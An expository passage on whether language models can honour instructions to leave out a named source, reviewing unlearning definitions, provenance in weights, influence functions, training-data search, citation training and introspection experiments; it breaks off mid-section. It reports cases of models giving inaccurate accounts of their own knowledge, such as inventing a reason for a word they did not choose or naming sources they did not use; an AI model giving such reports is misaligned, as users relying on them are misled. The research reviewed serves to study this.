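# Can Language Models Leave Out Knowledge When They Cannot Tell Where It Came From?

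## What does an instruction to leave out a source ask of a model?

An exclusion instruction is a request that a language model answer without using a named source, period or body of knowledge. For example, a programmer who wants a new version of a software library may tell the model not to use code under a restrictive licence, because code derived from the old library would have to carry the old licence. A researcher testing how well a model forecasts may ask it to predict an election as if it were still the year before the vote. A teacher may ask for an explanation of a theory that does not draw on the class textbook, so that students can compare the two.

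A person who had never seen the code, the election result or the textbook could do all this without trying. A language model has usually seen such material, because developers train it on a very large collection of text. They have the model predict the next word or fragment of a word, and after each round of predictions the training program adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the right continuation becomes slightly more probable. After training, the model keeps the weights but not the documents. Its parametric knowledge is what it can produce from the weights alone. Its context is the text that a user has given it or that it has opened in the current session.

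A book can be kept out of a model's context by not putting it there, but there is no equally simple way to remove knowledge from the model's weights. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that a model is not a database, so nobody can find the entry for one document in the weights and delete it. A model told to leave out a source has probably already learned from it, so the model has to exclude that knowledge itself.

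### Access, mention and influence

"Don't use this textbook" can mean that the model should not open the book, should not quote or mention it, or should not let anything it learned from the book affect the answer. People rarely say which they mean. Willison (2026), in *Can coding agents relicense open source through a “clean room” implementation*, reports that the maintainer of chardet, a Python library that detects text encodings, banned both access to the old code and influence from it when he had Anthropic's model Claude rewrite the library.

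Logs can settle the question of access. The log of a session lists the files that the model opened, the searches it ran and the pages it fetched, and if the log is complete and the textbook is not in it, the model did not open the textbook. (Someone should also look for back doors, such as a search result that quotes three pages of it.)

To check whether a model has obeyed a ban on mention, a reader examines its output and any reasoning it shows. A text search can find a title or a copied paragraph, but identifying a close paraphrase takes some judgement. If the reader finds none of these, the model has achieved surface compliance. This standard is slightly odd because a model that candidly adds a note naming the textbook it avoided breaks the ban on mention, even though it may have fully respected the ban on influence.

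Neither the log nor the output can establish whether a source influenced the answer. Suppose the answer contains a correct fact that is also in the textbook. The log has no record of where the fact came from, because the model learned it before the session began. The output contains the fact, but the model could have learned it from an encyclopedia or made a sensible guess. The textbook may also have influenced the order of topics or the choice of example without supplying any facts. Similarly, a model that knows who won an election may cite only polls from before the cutoff and still give the winner a 70% chance, when it would have said 55% without that knowledge. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tests this kind of request, the prompted cutoff, and reports far less success when later events bear on the answer only as causes than when the question is about them directly.

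Detecting a shift from 55% to 70% requires knowing the original 55%. Any definition of a source's influence has to refer to the answer the model would have given without that source.

### Full compliance as a formula

Research on unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if some data had not been in its training set, supplies the missing comparison. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, define success there as indistinguishability from a model that developers retrain without the data in question. The same standard, carried over to an instruction, gives a definition of full compliance:

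P(a | q, x; D) = P(a | q; D∖S), for every possible answer a

- D is the whole of the training data.
- S is the barred source, a document or set of documents within D. D∖S is everything in D except S.
- q is the question or task, and x is the exclusion instruction that names S.
- P is the probability of the answer a. The data after the semicolon are the data that trained the model.

The left side of the formula describes the model that people actually have, which learned from everything and has received the instruction. The right side describes the reference model, which was trained without S and needs no instruction. The formula compares probabilities because a model's output usually involves some chance, so a single answer is only one of those it might give. Training involves chance too, so strictly the right side averages over all the models that training on D∖S might produce. The two sides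 have to match for every question in the task, since a model could pass on one question and fail on another.

Exact equality is unrealistic, so Yoon and colleagues allow a tolerance. One common version has two parameters, ε and δ. For any set of answers, the probability under either model may be at most e^ε times the probability under the other, plus δ. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.001, an answer that the reference model gives 2% of the time must appear between about 1.7% and 2.3% of the time, so a model that gives it too rarely also fails.

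Yoon and colleagues would not count an instruction as unlearning, because it leaves the weights unchanged, and they class prompts among the external filters on a model's output. But their definition allows models to be compared by behaviour instead of weights, and the formula above compares only behaviour. In principle, the formula allows for a model that holds all of S but answers exactly as if it did not.

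### A fact in one document, a fact in forty, and a method

Suppose the theory in the teacher's request is seafloor spreading, in which new ocean floor forms at underwater ridges and moves outward. The textbook S contains the author's own measurement of how fast one ridge spreads, which appears nowhere else in the training data. It also gives the year of a survey voyage, which appears in 39 other documents. Finally, it calculates the age of a stretch of seafloor by dividing its distance from the ridge by the spreading rate, a style of reasoning that appears in thousands of other training texts. The percentages below are only illustrative.

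| What the model learned | Documents that teach it | Correct before the instruction | Correct in the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ridge's spreading rate | 1 | 90% | 3% |
| The year of the voyage | 40 | 90% | 89% |
| Dividing distance by rate to get an age | thousands | 95% | 95% |

To comply fully, the instructed model has to reproduce the last column. For the spreading rate, it has to drop from 90% to 3% rather than zero, because the reference model can roughly estimate how fast ridges spread and will sometimes give the exact figure by chance. Always refusing to answer would therefore miss the target too. For this reason, Yoon and colleagues criticize unlearning tests that reward a model simply for failing to give the answer. They also concede that a retrained model may make up answers where it lacks evidence, so full compliance can include a confident wrong number. Most teachers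 would presumably prefer "I don't know", which is reasonable, but that is a different request about how the model should behave when it lacks knowledge.

The formula gives the opposite result for the year of the voyage. Removing one of the forty documents leaves 39, so the reference model can still give the year, and the instructed model should too. A model that suppressed everything it recognised from the textbook would be wrong to withhold the year, and it would also be wrong to stop dividing distances by rates.

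That last result depends on S being a small share of the material from which the model learned the method. Yoon and colleagues describe a model that became better at mathematics in general after its developers trained it, without permission, on worked mathematical reasoning from another company's model. If the model would not have improved without that material, removing the material's influence means losing the improvement, even on problems the material never contained. The programmer's request may be closer to this case than to the teacher's, because all the code under a family of licences could be a large share of the material from which a model learned to program.

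"Knowledge from S" is therefore ambiguous. It might mean whatever S contains, in which case the instruction bars the year and the method along with the spreading rate. It might mean anything that S helped to teach, however slightly, which bars part of nearly everything the model knows. Or it might mean what the model would lack without S, which bars only the spreading rate. The formula uses this last reading, as do Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, who measure how a model's predictions change when training omits one document. They proposed this because most other measures of memorization largely track how often a text occurs in the training data. A model may therefore depend least on any single source for the text it recites most fluently, because that text occurs in many sources.

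An uncomfortable consequence of this reading is that the model could keep giving the year even if the publishers of all forty documents separately asked for their own to be left out, because each request would leave 39 other documents that teach it. Only a request that named all forty together would require the model to leave the year out.

Leaving out a source is harder when other documents have copied from it. Suppose the 39 other documents are lecture notes whose writers took the year from the textbook. They stay in D∖S, because the reference model's training set lacks only the book and still includes text that drew on it. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how much can survive a deletion. Liu and colleagues trained language models from scratch, the largest with 2.8 billion weights,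 and collected passages of 50 tokens (words or fragments of words) whose second half a model reproduced exactly when given the first. They then deleted every exact copy of those passages from the training data and trained again. The new models still completed about 40% of the passages word for word. Some had near-duplicates elsewhere in the data, some survived in shorter fragments, and some were patterns, such as counting, that a model can continue without having seen them. When Liu and colleagues also deleted partial matches, the figure fell to about 1%.

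These were small models by current standards, and the test concerned exact wording. A fact can be restated in many more ways than a 50-token string can be nearly copied, so sources probably overlap more in their facts. The outcome also depends on what counts as part of S, which often has no natural boundary. Bogen and colleagues ask what it would take to remove Spiderman from an image model's training data. Deleting the copyrighted pictures would leave photographs of people in Halloween costumes, while deleting everything to do with comic books, spiders and the colours red and blue would remove far too much.

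### Identifying, holding back and reporting

To comply deliberately, a model has to identify the barred knowledge and then keep it from affecting the answer, even indirectly. If the model also reports on its compliance, the report has to be accurate about both steps. Each of these can fail separately. A model may easily identify the election result as barred and still rely on it. It may successfully withhold the year of the voyage after wrongly identifying it as barred. Or it may do neither step and still report that it has complied.

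Bogen and colleagues observe that a system meant to keep Spiderman out of its output has probably had to learn about Spiderman, since a filter cannot block what it cannot recognise. Similarly, a model needs some knowledge of the textbook's spreading rate to identify and avoid it. That knowledge has to be active enough for the model to recognise what to avoid, but must not affect the answer in any other way.

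A model also needs to do more than recognise the contents of S. With a perfect memory of the textbook, it could identify the year of the voyage as part of it, but it would also need information about the other 39 documents to apply the formula. It needs provenance, meaning which training document or documents a piece of knowledge came from.

### Doyle's records and Harman's objection

A program can keep track of provenance by recording it at the time of learning. The computer scientist Jon Doyle described a program that does this, called a truth maintenance system, in 1979, and he restates how it works in *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision* (Doyle, 1992). The program stores reasons and items, which may be beliefs, rules or procedures. A reason has three parts: a list of items that must be held, a list of items that must not be held, and the item that follows if both conditions are met.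 The program holds an item only if a non-circular chain of reasons supports it. When someone deletes a reason, the program rechecks which items still have support.

Such a program would handle the teacher's request easily. It would delete the reasons that rest on the textbook. The spreading rate would lose its only support and be removed, while the year of the voyage would stay because it still has 39 reasons. The method would also stay if it has its own entry. When no reason depends on the absence of another item, Doyle says the work of updating grows at worst with the cube of the number of beliefs involved, and is typically much less.

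Even this program can still be influenced by a source it has dropped. Suppose it has two rules, one to believe A unless it believes B, and the other to believe B unless it believes A. The textbook asserts A, so the program believes A and not B. If we then delete the textbook, the two rules permit either belief, but the program keeps A because Doyle designed it to change as little as possible. A program that had never had the textbook might have believed B. By the formula's standard, this is leakage, the influence of barred knowledge despite the instruction, even though the program's records are complete.

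The philosopher Gilbert Harman argued in *Change in View* (1986) that people keep no such records and should not try to. In a classic experiment, Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975, *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*) gave students false feedback on an unfamiliar task, then explained thoroughly that the feedback had been random. The students' impressions of their own ability could persist after this explanation. Harman took results like this to show that people do not track which beliefs rest on which, and so cannot tell when a belief has lost its support. He also argued that memory is limited, and that storing the original evidence for every belief would "clutter one's mind with a lot of unimportant matters" (quoted in Millgram 1991, *Harman's Hardness Arguments*). He concluded that people may keep a belief whose origin they have forgotten, and should drop it only if they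 come to believe that the reasons for it were bad.

Millgram replied that this is a difficulty for people but not for computers, which can easily store reasons and follow them. Doyle, too, thought that a useful program need not resemble human psychology. Both were right about programs designed to keep records. But ordinary training adjusts a language model's weights without recording reasons, and in that respect the model is more like Harman's forgetful people than like Doyle's program.

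A belief can be reasonable even when its holder has forgotten where it came from. Feldman (1989), reviewing Harman's book, gave the example of his own belief that Mario Cuomo was governor of New York. He could not recall how he had first learned it, but he knew that he was generally right about prominent politicians and that nobody had corrected him lately, which was enough to justify the belief. A model might defend the year of the voyage in the same way. That defence is irrelevant to the teacher's request, which depends on where the knowledge came from. A good reason to believe the year now does not show where the model learned it.

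## Do a model's weights keep a record of where its knowledge came from?

Ordinary training does not store a source next to each fact. Developers cut a long book, such as the textbook on seafloor spreading, into passages, and only one of these contains the title page. The passage that gives the year of the survey voyage may not name the book or its author. The training program also often packs several documents into one sequence to make full use of the hardware, so the passage may come straight after an unrelated document, such as a recipe.

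After each round of predictions, the program works out a small change for every weight. It averages these changes over a batch of many sequences and updates the weights once:

new weights = old weights − η × average gradient of the batch

The gradient of a passage lists, for each weight, how fast the model's error on that passage would grow if the weight increased. η sets the size of the step. Because the step uses the average of the gradients in a batch, nobody can tell from a 0.002 rise in one weight how much came from the textbook and how much from the soup. Every later batch changes the same weights again.

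This procedure doesn't reward a model for keeping a record of the source. A model that predicts the year correctly gets the same score whether or not it could name the textbook. It can learn to connect the year with the textbook if some text does so, such as lecture notes that cite the textbook for that year. But it learns this connection as one more fact, and could learn it just as well if the developers had left the textbook out of the training data.

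### Facts that outlast the sentences that state them

A model can also learn a fact from text that never states it. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on Wikipedia and tested it on facts such as the capital of Poland. For each fact the model had learned, they removed every sentence they could find that mentioned both names, such as Poland and Warsaw. For less common names, they also removed sentences that mentioned only one of the two. They then trained a new model on the remaining text. On the 3,221 facts for which Wikipedia had contained reasonable evidence, accuracy fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%.

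The drop was small because gains offset many of the losses. The first model answered about 660 of the facts correctly. The new model lost 261 of these and gained roughly 160 others. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the gains to less competition between answers. With Warsaw mostly gone from the data, for example, the model could answer Prague for the Czech Republic. About 400 facts survived the removal, probably in part because names take many forms and the filter missed some sentences. The model may have inferred other facts from related text. By the standard of full compliance, a model that must leave out what it learned from the deleted sentences should still give those 400 answers and lose the other 261. It is hard to see how a model could distinguish the two groups.

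### A trace of when, but hardly of where

Training leaves some trace of its history in the model. In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model from Meta, on six datasets in sequence (fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller set of texts). The datasets held questions and answers about 16,000 historical figures. The researchers replaced each name with a random string so that the model could not draw on earlier training about that person. Each person also appeared in only one dataset, so the researchers knew exactly when each string first appeared in training.

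They then asked the model new questions about these people and recorded its activations, the numbers its layers compute as they process text. When they averaged the activations for each dataset and projected the averages onto a plane, the six points lay on a straight line in the order of training. They also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that use a weighted sum of the activations to choose between two answers. Probes that separated people in the first dataset from people in the sixth were right more than 90% of the time, even on people left out of the probes' training. Neighbouring datasets were harder to tell apart.

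A probe reads the activations from outside, so its success does not show that the model can use the same information. To test this, Krasheninnikov and colleagues took a model they had fine-tuned in two stages and trained it further to say which stage a name came from. It was right 79.8% of the time on names left out of this extra training, compared with 50% for guessing. The extra training used thousands of labelled examples, and it remains open whether a model can access the information without them.

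Even a perfect answer to this question would not identify a fact's source. A choice between A and B carries at most one bit of information. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) reports that the open model OLMo 2 trained on 3.2 billion documents, and picking out one of them takes about 32 bits. A fact that appears in forty documents also has forty training dates. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained a model again on an earlier dataset, that dataset's point moved to the most recent end of the line. Longer training on a dataset moved its point in the same direction. The year of the voyage could therefore look recent because one set of lecture notes came late or because many documents repeat it. The signal also does not show when a document was written, since a newspaper from 1950 may appear on the last day of training.

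One of their tests came closer to tracing knowledge to a particular text. They put every person in both stages but asked different questions in each, then trained probes to tell which stage had contained a given question. The probes were right only about 60% of the time, and the signal disappeared after further training on the mixed data.

There are good reasons to doubt that the stronger result carries over to pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from its full collection of text. The experiment used clean, separate datasets with no people in common, and the largest model had 8 billion weights. Developers usually shuffle pretraining documents, so there are no separate stages to detect, and passages from one book may lie far apart. Thirty further passes through shuffled data cut the probes' accuracy from over 90% to about 63%. However, the lines from separate fine-tuning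 runs were roughly parallel, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues suspect that the direction already existed in the model before fine-tuning. If so, pretraining may leave a similar trace, but they did not test whether anyone could use it to recover the order of pretraining data.

### Training a model to cite its documents

Developers can train a model to link its knowledge to the source. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, did this with 100,000 short documents about invented people. Each fact appeared in only one document, and each document had an identifier made from pieces of the surnames in it. They inserted the identifiers in the text and continued training a model with 1.1 billion weights on these documents. They then trained the model to answer questions about half of the documents and cite their identifiers,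 and tested it on the other half.

How well the model could name a fact's source depended heavily on where the identifier appeared. When it appeared once, at the end, the model learned to produce it after a whole document but could rarely produce it from a single fact. When it appeared after every sentence, the model's first choice of identifier was right for 47% of the questions it had answered correctly. A model trained with a single identifier at the end also did reasonably well if it recited the rest of the document before naming it. The model needed to see the same document several times with its sentences in different orders. Khalifa and colleagues also had to stop it from attending to other documents packed into the same sequence, because otherwise it linked a document's identifier to facts from neighbouring documents.

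Invented biographies are much tidier than real text, in which one document may contain hundreds of loosely related claims. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CitePretrain*, tried the same idea on about 390 million tokens from Wikipedia, web pages, scientific papers and a set of invented documents that no model had seen before. They used titles as identifiers. Their method, Active Indexing, adds two kinds of artificial text to the training data:

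- In the forward direction, another language model picks out the main people, places and concepts in a document and writes questions and answers about them that name the document's title. This trains the model to go from a source to its facts.
- In the backward direction, the program groups a passage with two to four related passages from other documents. A language model writes a question that needs several of them, with an answer that cites a title after each claim. This trains the model to go from facts to their sources.

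The additions were seven times as long as the original documents. The model was then trained on a few thousand example questions to cite its sources. At test time, it had no documents in its context, and the program restricted its citations to titles in the collection.

Huang and colleagues compared this with a model that had only practised citing and with one that had also seen each title at the end of a passage. The figures show citation precision for Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, and for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Citation precision is the share of citations that supported the claim or, for the papers and invented documents, matched the document behind the question.

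| Documents | Practice only | Titles at end of passages | Active Indexing | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 20.0% | 24.1% | 30.9% | 23.0% |
| Web pages | 5.9% | 8.9% | 29.3% | 0.0% |
| Scientific papers | 0.6% | 2.4% | 32.6% | 0.0% |
| Invented documents | 0.9% | 2.4% | 24.4% | not tested |

Active Indexing clearly helps, but about seven in ten citations were still wrong. The zeros for GPT-4.1 look worse than they are, partly because many web pages had no usable title. Huang and colleagues had a language model make up titles for those pages, and GPT-4.1 could hardly have known them. They also could not restrict GPT-4.1's citations to real titles. GPT-4.1 is an old model, and newer ones may well do better. Still, GPT-4.1's answers to the questions about scientific papers scored 93 out of 100 for accuracy, but none of its citations named the right paper.

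Wikipedia is the exception because its titles are easy to guess. The title of an article about a person is usually that person's name, which often appears in the question. In a preliminary test on trivia questions, a small model with no training on titles gave the right answer 35% of the time but cited the right article 60% of the time, so it often named the right article without giving the right answer. A model that cites Wikipedia well may therefore just be naming the subject of the question.

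The trained models learned more than how to match titles by resemblance. In a separate run on the invented documents alone, Huang and colleagues picked out the questions for which hundreds of other titles resembled the question and answer more closely than the true title did. Precision on these questions was still about 40%, against 56% for the easiest questions.

Even a correct citation only identifies a document that supports the answer, and the model may have learned the answer from a different one. In one check, 7% of the answers cited a document that supported them but was not the one the question was based on, and the scoring marked these as wrong. Any of the forty documents would be a correct citation for the year of the voyage, so citing one would not show whether the model could still give the year without the textbook.

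A model can name a source dataset more easily than a source document. Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DebugLM*, fine-tuned two models with 8 billion weights on five datasets and trained them to add a tag naming the dataset a question belonged to when a special marker preceded the question. The tags were right about 96% of the time. The models also learned to refuse questions from a dataset that the prompt barred. They nearly always refused those questions and almost never refused questions from the other four datasets.

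This is the closest thing here to an exclusion instruction that works, but the task was easy. The datasets covered quite different subjects, including medical advice and invented authors, and a separate classifier with only 1 billion weights identified them slightly more often, at about 98%. Recognising the subject may have been enough. Mo and colleagues argue against this explanation because the tags stayed mostly correct when the models could answer only with a letter, while methods that matched the answer's text to the training data failed. But the models could still read the question, which also reveals the subject. Even when the tags work, refusing to answer is not full compliance. Mo and colleagues leave open whether tags would work for millions of overlapping sources, and adding them to a finished model requires further training.

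### Estimating what a document contributed

Researchers can also look for provenance from outside, without relying on the model's own citations. Influence functions estimate how a model's predictions would change if its developers had trained it without a given document. This is close to the comparison that defines full compliance, but it avoids training a second model. For a training document z and an answer q, the usual formula is:

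I(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

- L is the model's loss on a text, which is higher when the model finds the text less probable.
- ∇L(z) and ∇L(q) are the gradients of the loss for the document and the answer.
- H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average training loss curves as the weights change. Its inverse accounts for the fact that removing a document shifts the weights further in directions where the loss is flat.

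A large positive value means that learning from z and learning q push the weights in similar directions, so removing z should make q less probable. The calculation requires the weights and the training data, and for a large model H⁻¹ is far too big to compute exactly. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) made the calculation feasible for a model with 8 billion weights by compressing the gradients and approximating H. They could then search all 365 million passages of the model's training data. The stored gradients alone took up 87 terabytes, and OLMo 2 trained on nearly thirty times as much text as this model.

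Chang and colleagues found that the passages with the most influence on a fact are often not the ones that state it. They compared their method with BM25, a standard search formula that ranks passages by the words they share with a query. BM25 put a passage that stated the fact in its top ten for 85% of facts, and the influence method did so for 52%. But when they trained the model for one more step on a retrieved passage, those from the influence method raised the probability of the right answer over two and a half times as much as those from BM25. For a question about a Dutch writer's native language, one top result said only that the writer was born in Amsterdam. Other influential passages only reinforced a name or a type of answer. Influential passages stated the fact more often as models grew, so the mismatch may be smaller in today's much larger models.

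That extra training step measures how a passage would change the finished model, which may differ from how it changed the model during training. If the model learned a common fact early on, the passages that state it may barely change the finished model's weights, so they receive low scores. Retraining without the passages is a better test, but it takes a lot of computation. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, needed about 5,700 hours of processor time to check its attributions this way.

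Sindlinger and colleagues used their retrained models to test whether influence functions could find the sentences whose removal had made the model lose a fact. With the best method, at most 35% of the top ten results mentioned both names in the fact, and for the model trained on Wikipedia, 26% did. Most of the other results mentioned one name. Some of these may have helped the model learn the fact, but the list would be little help to a publisher who wanted to know whether its book had taught the model that fact. The method did much better on some patterns of grammar, with up to 86% of the top results containing the pattern. The researchers used only small models and trained each one once.

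Influence estimates also call for caution because the formula assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss. This rarely happens with language models, and the usual corrections change what the formula measures. Retraining also gives somewhat different results each time. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates only weakly matched the actual effect of removing or reweighting data. Influence functions can also miss the combined effect of a group of documents, such as the forty that give the year of the voyage, because each one could correctly score near zero.

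### Searching the training text

OLMoTrace takes the simpler approach of searching the training data for word-for-word matches to parts of a model's answer, without examining the weights. The program sorts every position in the training data in advance, alphabetically by the text that follows it, so it can find the longest match for any part of an answer without reading all the data. It keeps the longest and most unusual matches, fetches up to ten documents for each, and ranks the documents by BM25. For an answer of about 450 tokens, the search through 4.6 trillion tokens takes under five seconds.

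Searching a model's training data for the wording of its answers requires the complete data, which most companies keep private. Liu, Blanton and colleagues could build a tool that does this because the Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data for its OLMo models. They warn that a match does not show that a document caused the answer. In one example, a model's answer includes the claim that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, and the tool finds that wording in at least ten documents. The model may have learned the fact from any of them, or from thousands of others that word it differently.

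OLMoTrace also misses knowledge that the model expresses in new words, which is a serious weakness for a programmer who wants to avoid licensed code. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code with renamed variables, a change that does not affect how the code works. Each new name interrupted the match, and on passages of more than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace ranked the true source first 30 to 45 percentage points less often than a competing tool did. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that in translation, poetry and reasoning, matching phrases do not explain how a model combined several sources.

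Most people who give an exclusion instruction have neither the weights nor the training data, so they cannot use either method. They can try to infer from the model's outputs whether a document was in its training data, which is called membership inference, or they can ask the model where its answer came from.

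## Can a model say which source an answer came from?

When a user asks a model where its answer came from, the model's reply is a source report. Suppose a student asks this about the year of the survey voyage, and the model replies that the year is in the standard textbook on seafloor spreading. The reply could be accurate. But people often write about where they read things, and a model trained on their writing could give the same reply about any fact of this kind, wherever it had learned it.

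When a model names the source of an answer, its reply is evidence of that source only if a different source would have led to a different reply. *Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) applies this requirement to models' claims about consciousness. A model's report about an internal state counts as introspection if it depends causally on that state and the model does not merely infer it from visible text. A model that names a textbook because the question sounds academic is inferring from visible text, so its reply is not introspection.

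### Detecting a planted concept

Researchers seldom know a model's actual internal state, so they cannot check most introspective reports. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) avoided this problem by creating the state. To represent a concept such as dust, Lindsey gave Anthropic's Claude models the prompt "Tell me about dust", recorded the activations just before the reply, and subtracted the average activations for many other words. In a new conversation, Lindsey told the model that researchers might inject a thought into its activations and asked whether it detected one. On some trials, Lindsey added the dust representation to the activations while the model processed the question and replied.

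To pass, a model had to report an injection and then name the injected concept. If it could name the concept first, it might infer the injection from its own words. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 passed about 20% of the time when Lindsey injected the concept at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, the publicly released models never reported one, so lucky guesses cannot explain the 20%.

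The other 80% includes some odd failures. After an injection of "ocean", one reply denied detecting anything and then called the ocean calm. The result also depended on telling the model about injections beforehand. When Lindsey asked the model only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 replies suggested introspection. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and the rates may be higher in the much stronger models Anthropic has released since.

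Lindsey also ran a test closer to a source report. The model read a sentence and had to say the first word that came to mind, but Lindsey replaced its reply with a random word such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say this word, the model usually called it an accident. Lindsey then injected the concept of bread into the activations for the earlier sentence. Opus 4.1 called the word an accident less often, and sometimes made up a reason for choosing it. Injecting the concept after the word had no such effect. The model's answer therefore depended on its state before the reply, as introspection requires, but it was still wrong about who had chosen the word.

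Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found that a model's ability to detect an injected concept can depend heavily on the prompt. They injected a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model from Alibaba, only while it processed the first exchange of a conversation, then removed the injection and asked the model about it. With a plain question, the average probability of "yes" was 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one. When they added a document that explained how a model might access its earlier states, the figures rose to 39.9% and 0.8%. They also found a strong signal for "yes" in the model's intermediate layers, which the last few layers suppressed. A model that says "no" may therefore still contain the information.

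Such a document can also reduce accuracy. In Llama-3.3-70B, a model from Meta, accuracy averaged over trials with and without an injection fell from 75.2% to 37.9%, where guessing would score 50%. Qwen-32B reached its best accuracy, 84%, when the researchers asked vaguely whether some concept seemed salient and added meaningless filler text. A user has no obvious way to tell which wording will produce a reliable report.

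A yes-or-no question can also make a model look introspective when it is not. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into Llama-3.1-8B, a small model. It seemed to detect them up to 97% of the time, but the injections also made it more likely to say that humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the shift towards "yes" was almost identical for questions about the injection and for unrelated control questions (r = 0.999). Lindsey ran similar control questions on Claude and found no such shift. In Qwen-32B, responses to questions with obvious answers barely changed, but responses to questions about common misconceptions shifted by up to 26 percentage points.

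Harder questions avoid this problem because a general tendency to say "yes" does not help the model answer them. When Hahami and colleagues injected a concept into two sentences at different strengths, the model picked the stronger injection up to 83% of the time, against 50% for guessing. When they injected it into one of ten sentences, the model found the right one up to 88% of the time, against 10% for guessing. The model did better than chance on both tasks only when the injections were in the early layers.

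Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, looked for the components behind such reports. They asked three small models to say which of ten positions in a text contained an injection, or to answer "none". On the injected trials, the models found the right position between 44% and 66% of the time on average. The researchers had selected the concepts that the models located best, so these figures overstate how well the models locate concepts in general. They traced the reports to attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. One group of heads affected whether the model reported any position, and one or two heads in a later layer affected which position it reported. When the researchers reset the first group to its normal output, the models tended to answer "none" even when the later heads still carried the location.

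These experiments show that a model can sometimes report on its own activations, but they provide less evidence about whether it can trace where an activation came from. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues cite Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), who found that models able to detect injections could not reliably distinguish them from matched changes to the input text. If so, a model may detect that something is unusual without being able to tell whether it came from the text or from inside the model.

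### Reports about stored knowledge

An injected concept is a disturbance, and a model may detect it because it is out of place. Knowledge from a textbook is an ordinary part of the weights. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested whether models have special access to knowledge of this ordinary kind. They chose grammar because researchers can measure a model's knowledge of it without asking. For two nearly identical sentences, one of which breaks a rule, they calculated:

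direct preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

P is the probability the model assigns to the sentence as a piece of text. They then asked the model which sentence was better English and calculated a second preference from the probabilities it assigned to the two possible answers.

If a model can introspect, its answers should match its own direct preferences better than another model's. But this could also happen because the other model learned different things. Song and colleagues therefore tested 21 open models, including near twins that differed only in the random numbers that started their training. A model's answers predicted its twin's direct preferences about as well as its own. The models could do the task, since they picked the grammatical sentence well above chance by either method. A parallel experiment on word prediction also found no special access.

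Binder and colleagues (2025) had reported the opposite, that models predict their own behaviour better than other models can. But they had fine-tuned their models to do this, and Song and colleagues argue that differences between the models could explain the advantage. Song and colleagues' own result may not hold for current models. They tested 21 models, all from 2024, the largest of which had 405 billion weights, and none had been trained to introspect.

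A twin of the student's model that had never trained on the textbook could still name it as the source, because it could have learned from lecture notes that the answer was in the book. The student therefore cannot tell from the reply whether the book was in the training data.

### A choice between "context" and "knowledge"

In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) asked models the easier question of whether their answers came from a document in their context or from their parametric knowledge. This is the closest experiment so far to a test of source reports, because the researchers worked out part of what determines a model's report.

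The researchers started with 155 candidate facts about subjects such as capitals, chemical symbols, painters and inventors. In each run, a model read a one-sentence document and then answered a question. They had instructed it to use a relevant document even if the document contradicted its knowledge, and otherwise to answer from knowledge. They then asked it for the source of its answer, with "context" and "knowledge" as the only options.

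| Document | Answer | Expected report |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of France is Paris. | Paris | context |
| The capital of France is Tokyo. | Tokyo | context |
| The capital of Canada is Ottawa. | Paris | knowledge |
| Snow melted slowly on the hills. | Paris | knowledge |

A model could give the expected report by rereading the document, by checking the answer against its stored knowledge, or by using information left over from producing the answer. The researchers edited the model's key-value cache to distinguish between these possibilities.

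The cache is the model's working record of a conversation. For each token, every layer stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value. When the model processes a later token, it compares that token with the stored keys, and the better a key matches, the more of its value the model uses. The stored numbers also depend on the preceding text, so the word "France" in the question leaves different entries after a sentence about Tokyo than after a sentence about snow. Researchers can therefore keep the visible words fixed and change what the model computed when it read them.

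In the main experiments, Afendulev and colleagues made all their edits after the model had answered and before the source question. They first took runs in which the document named Tokyo and the model answered "Tokyo", and either deleted the document's entries or replaced them with entries for the sentence about Canada. The model still reported "context" in every run, even though it could quote the replacement sentence when asked. In runs where the model had answered "Paris" from memory, they inserted the sentence that says Paris is the capital of France, and the model still reported "knowledge" every time. Evidently, the model did not check the document again to decide what to report.

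Next, they paired runs with the same question and answer but different documents. In one run the model might have answered "Paris" after reading that Paris is the capital, and in the other after reading about snow. They copied the cached entries for the question and answer from one run (the donor) into the other (the recipient) and left the recipient's document unchanged. In all four models, every eligible report then matched the donor run. When the snow run was the donor, for example, a model reported "knowledge" although the sentence about Paris was still in its context. Copying entries from a run of the same kind changed no reports. When the researchers repeated the test with Wikipedia paragraphs, between 97.2% and 100% of reports matched the donor run.

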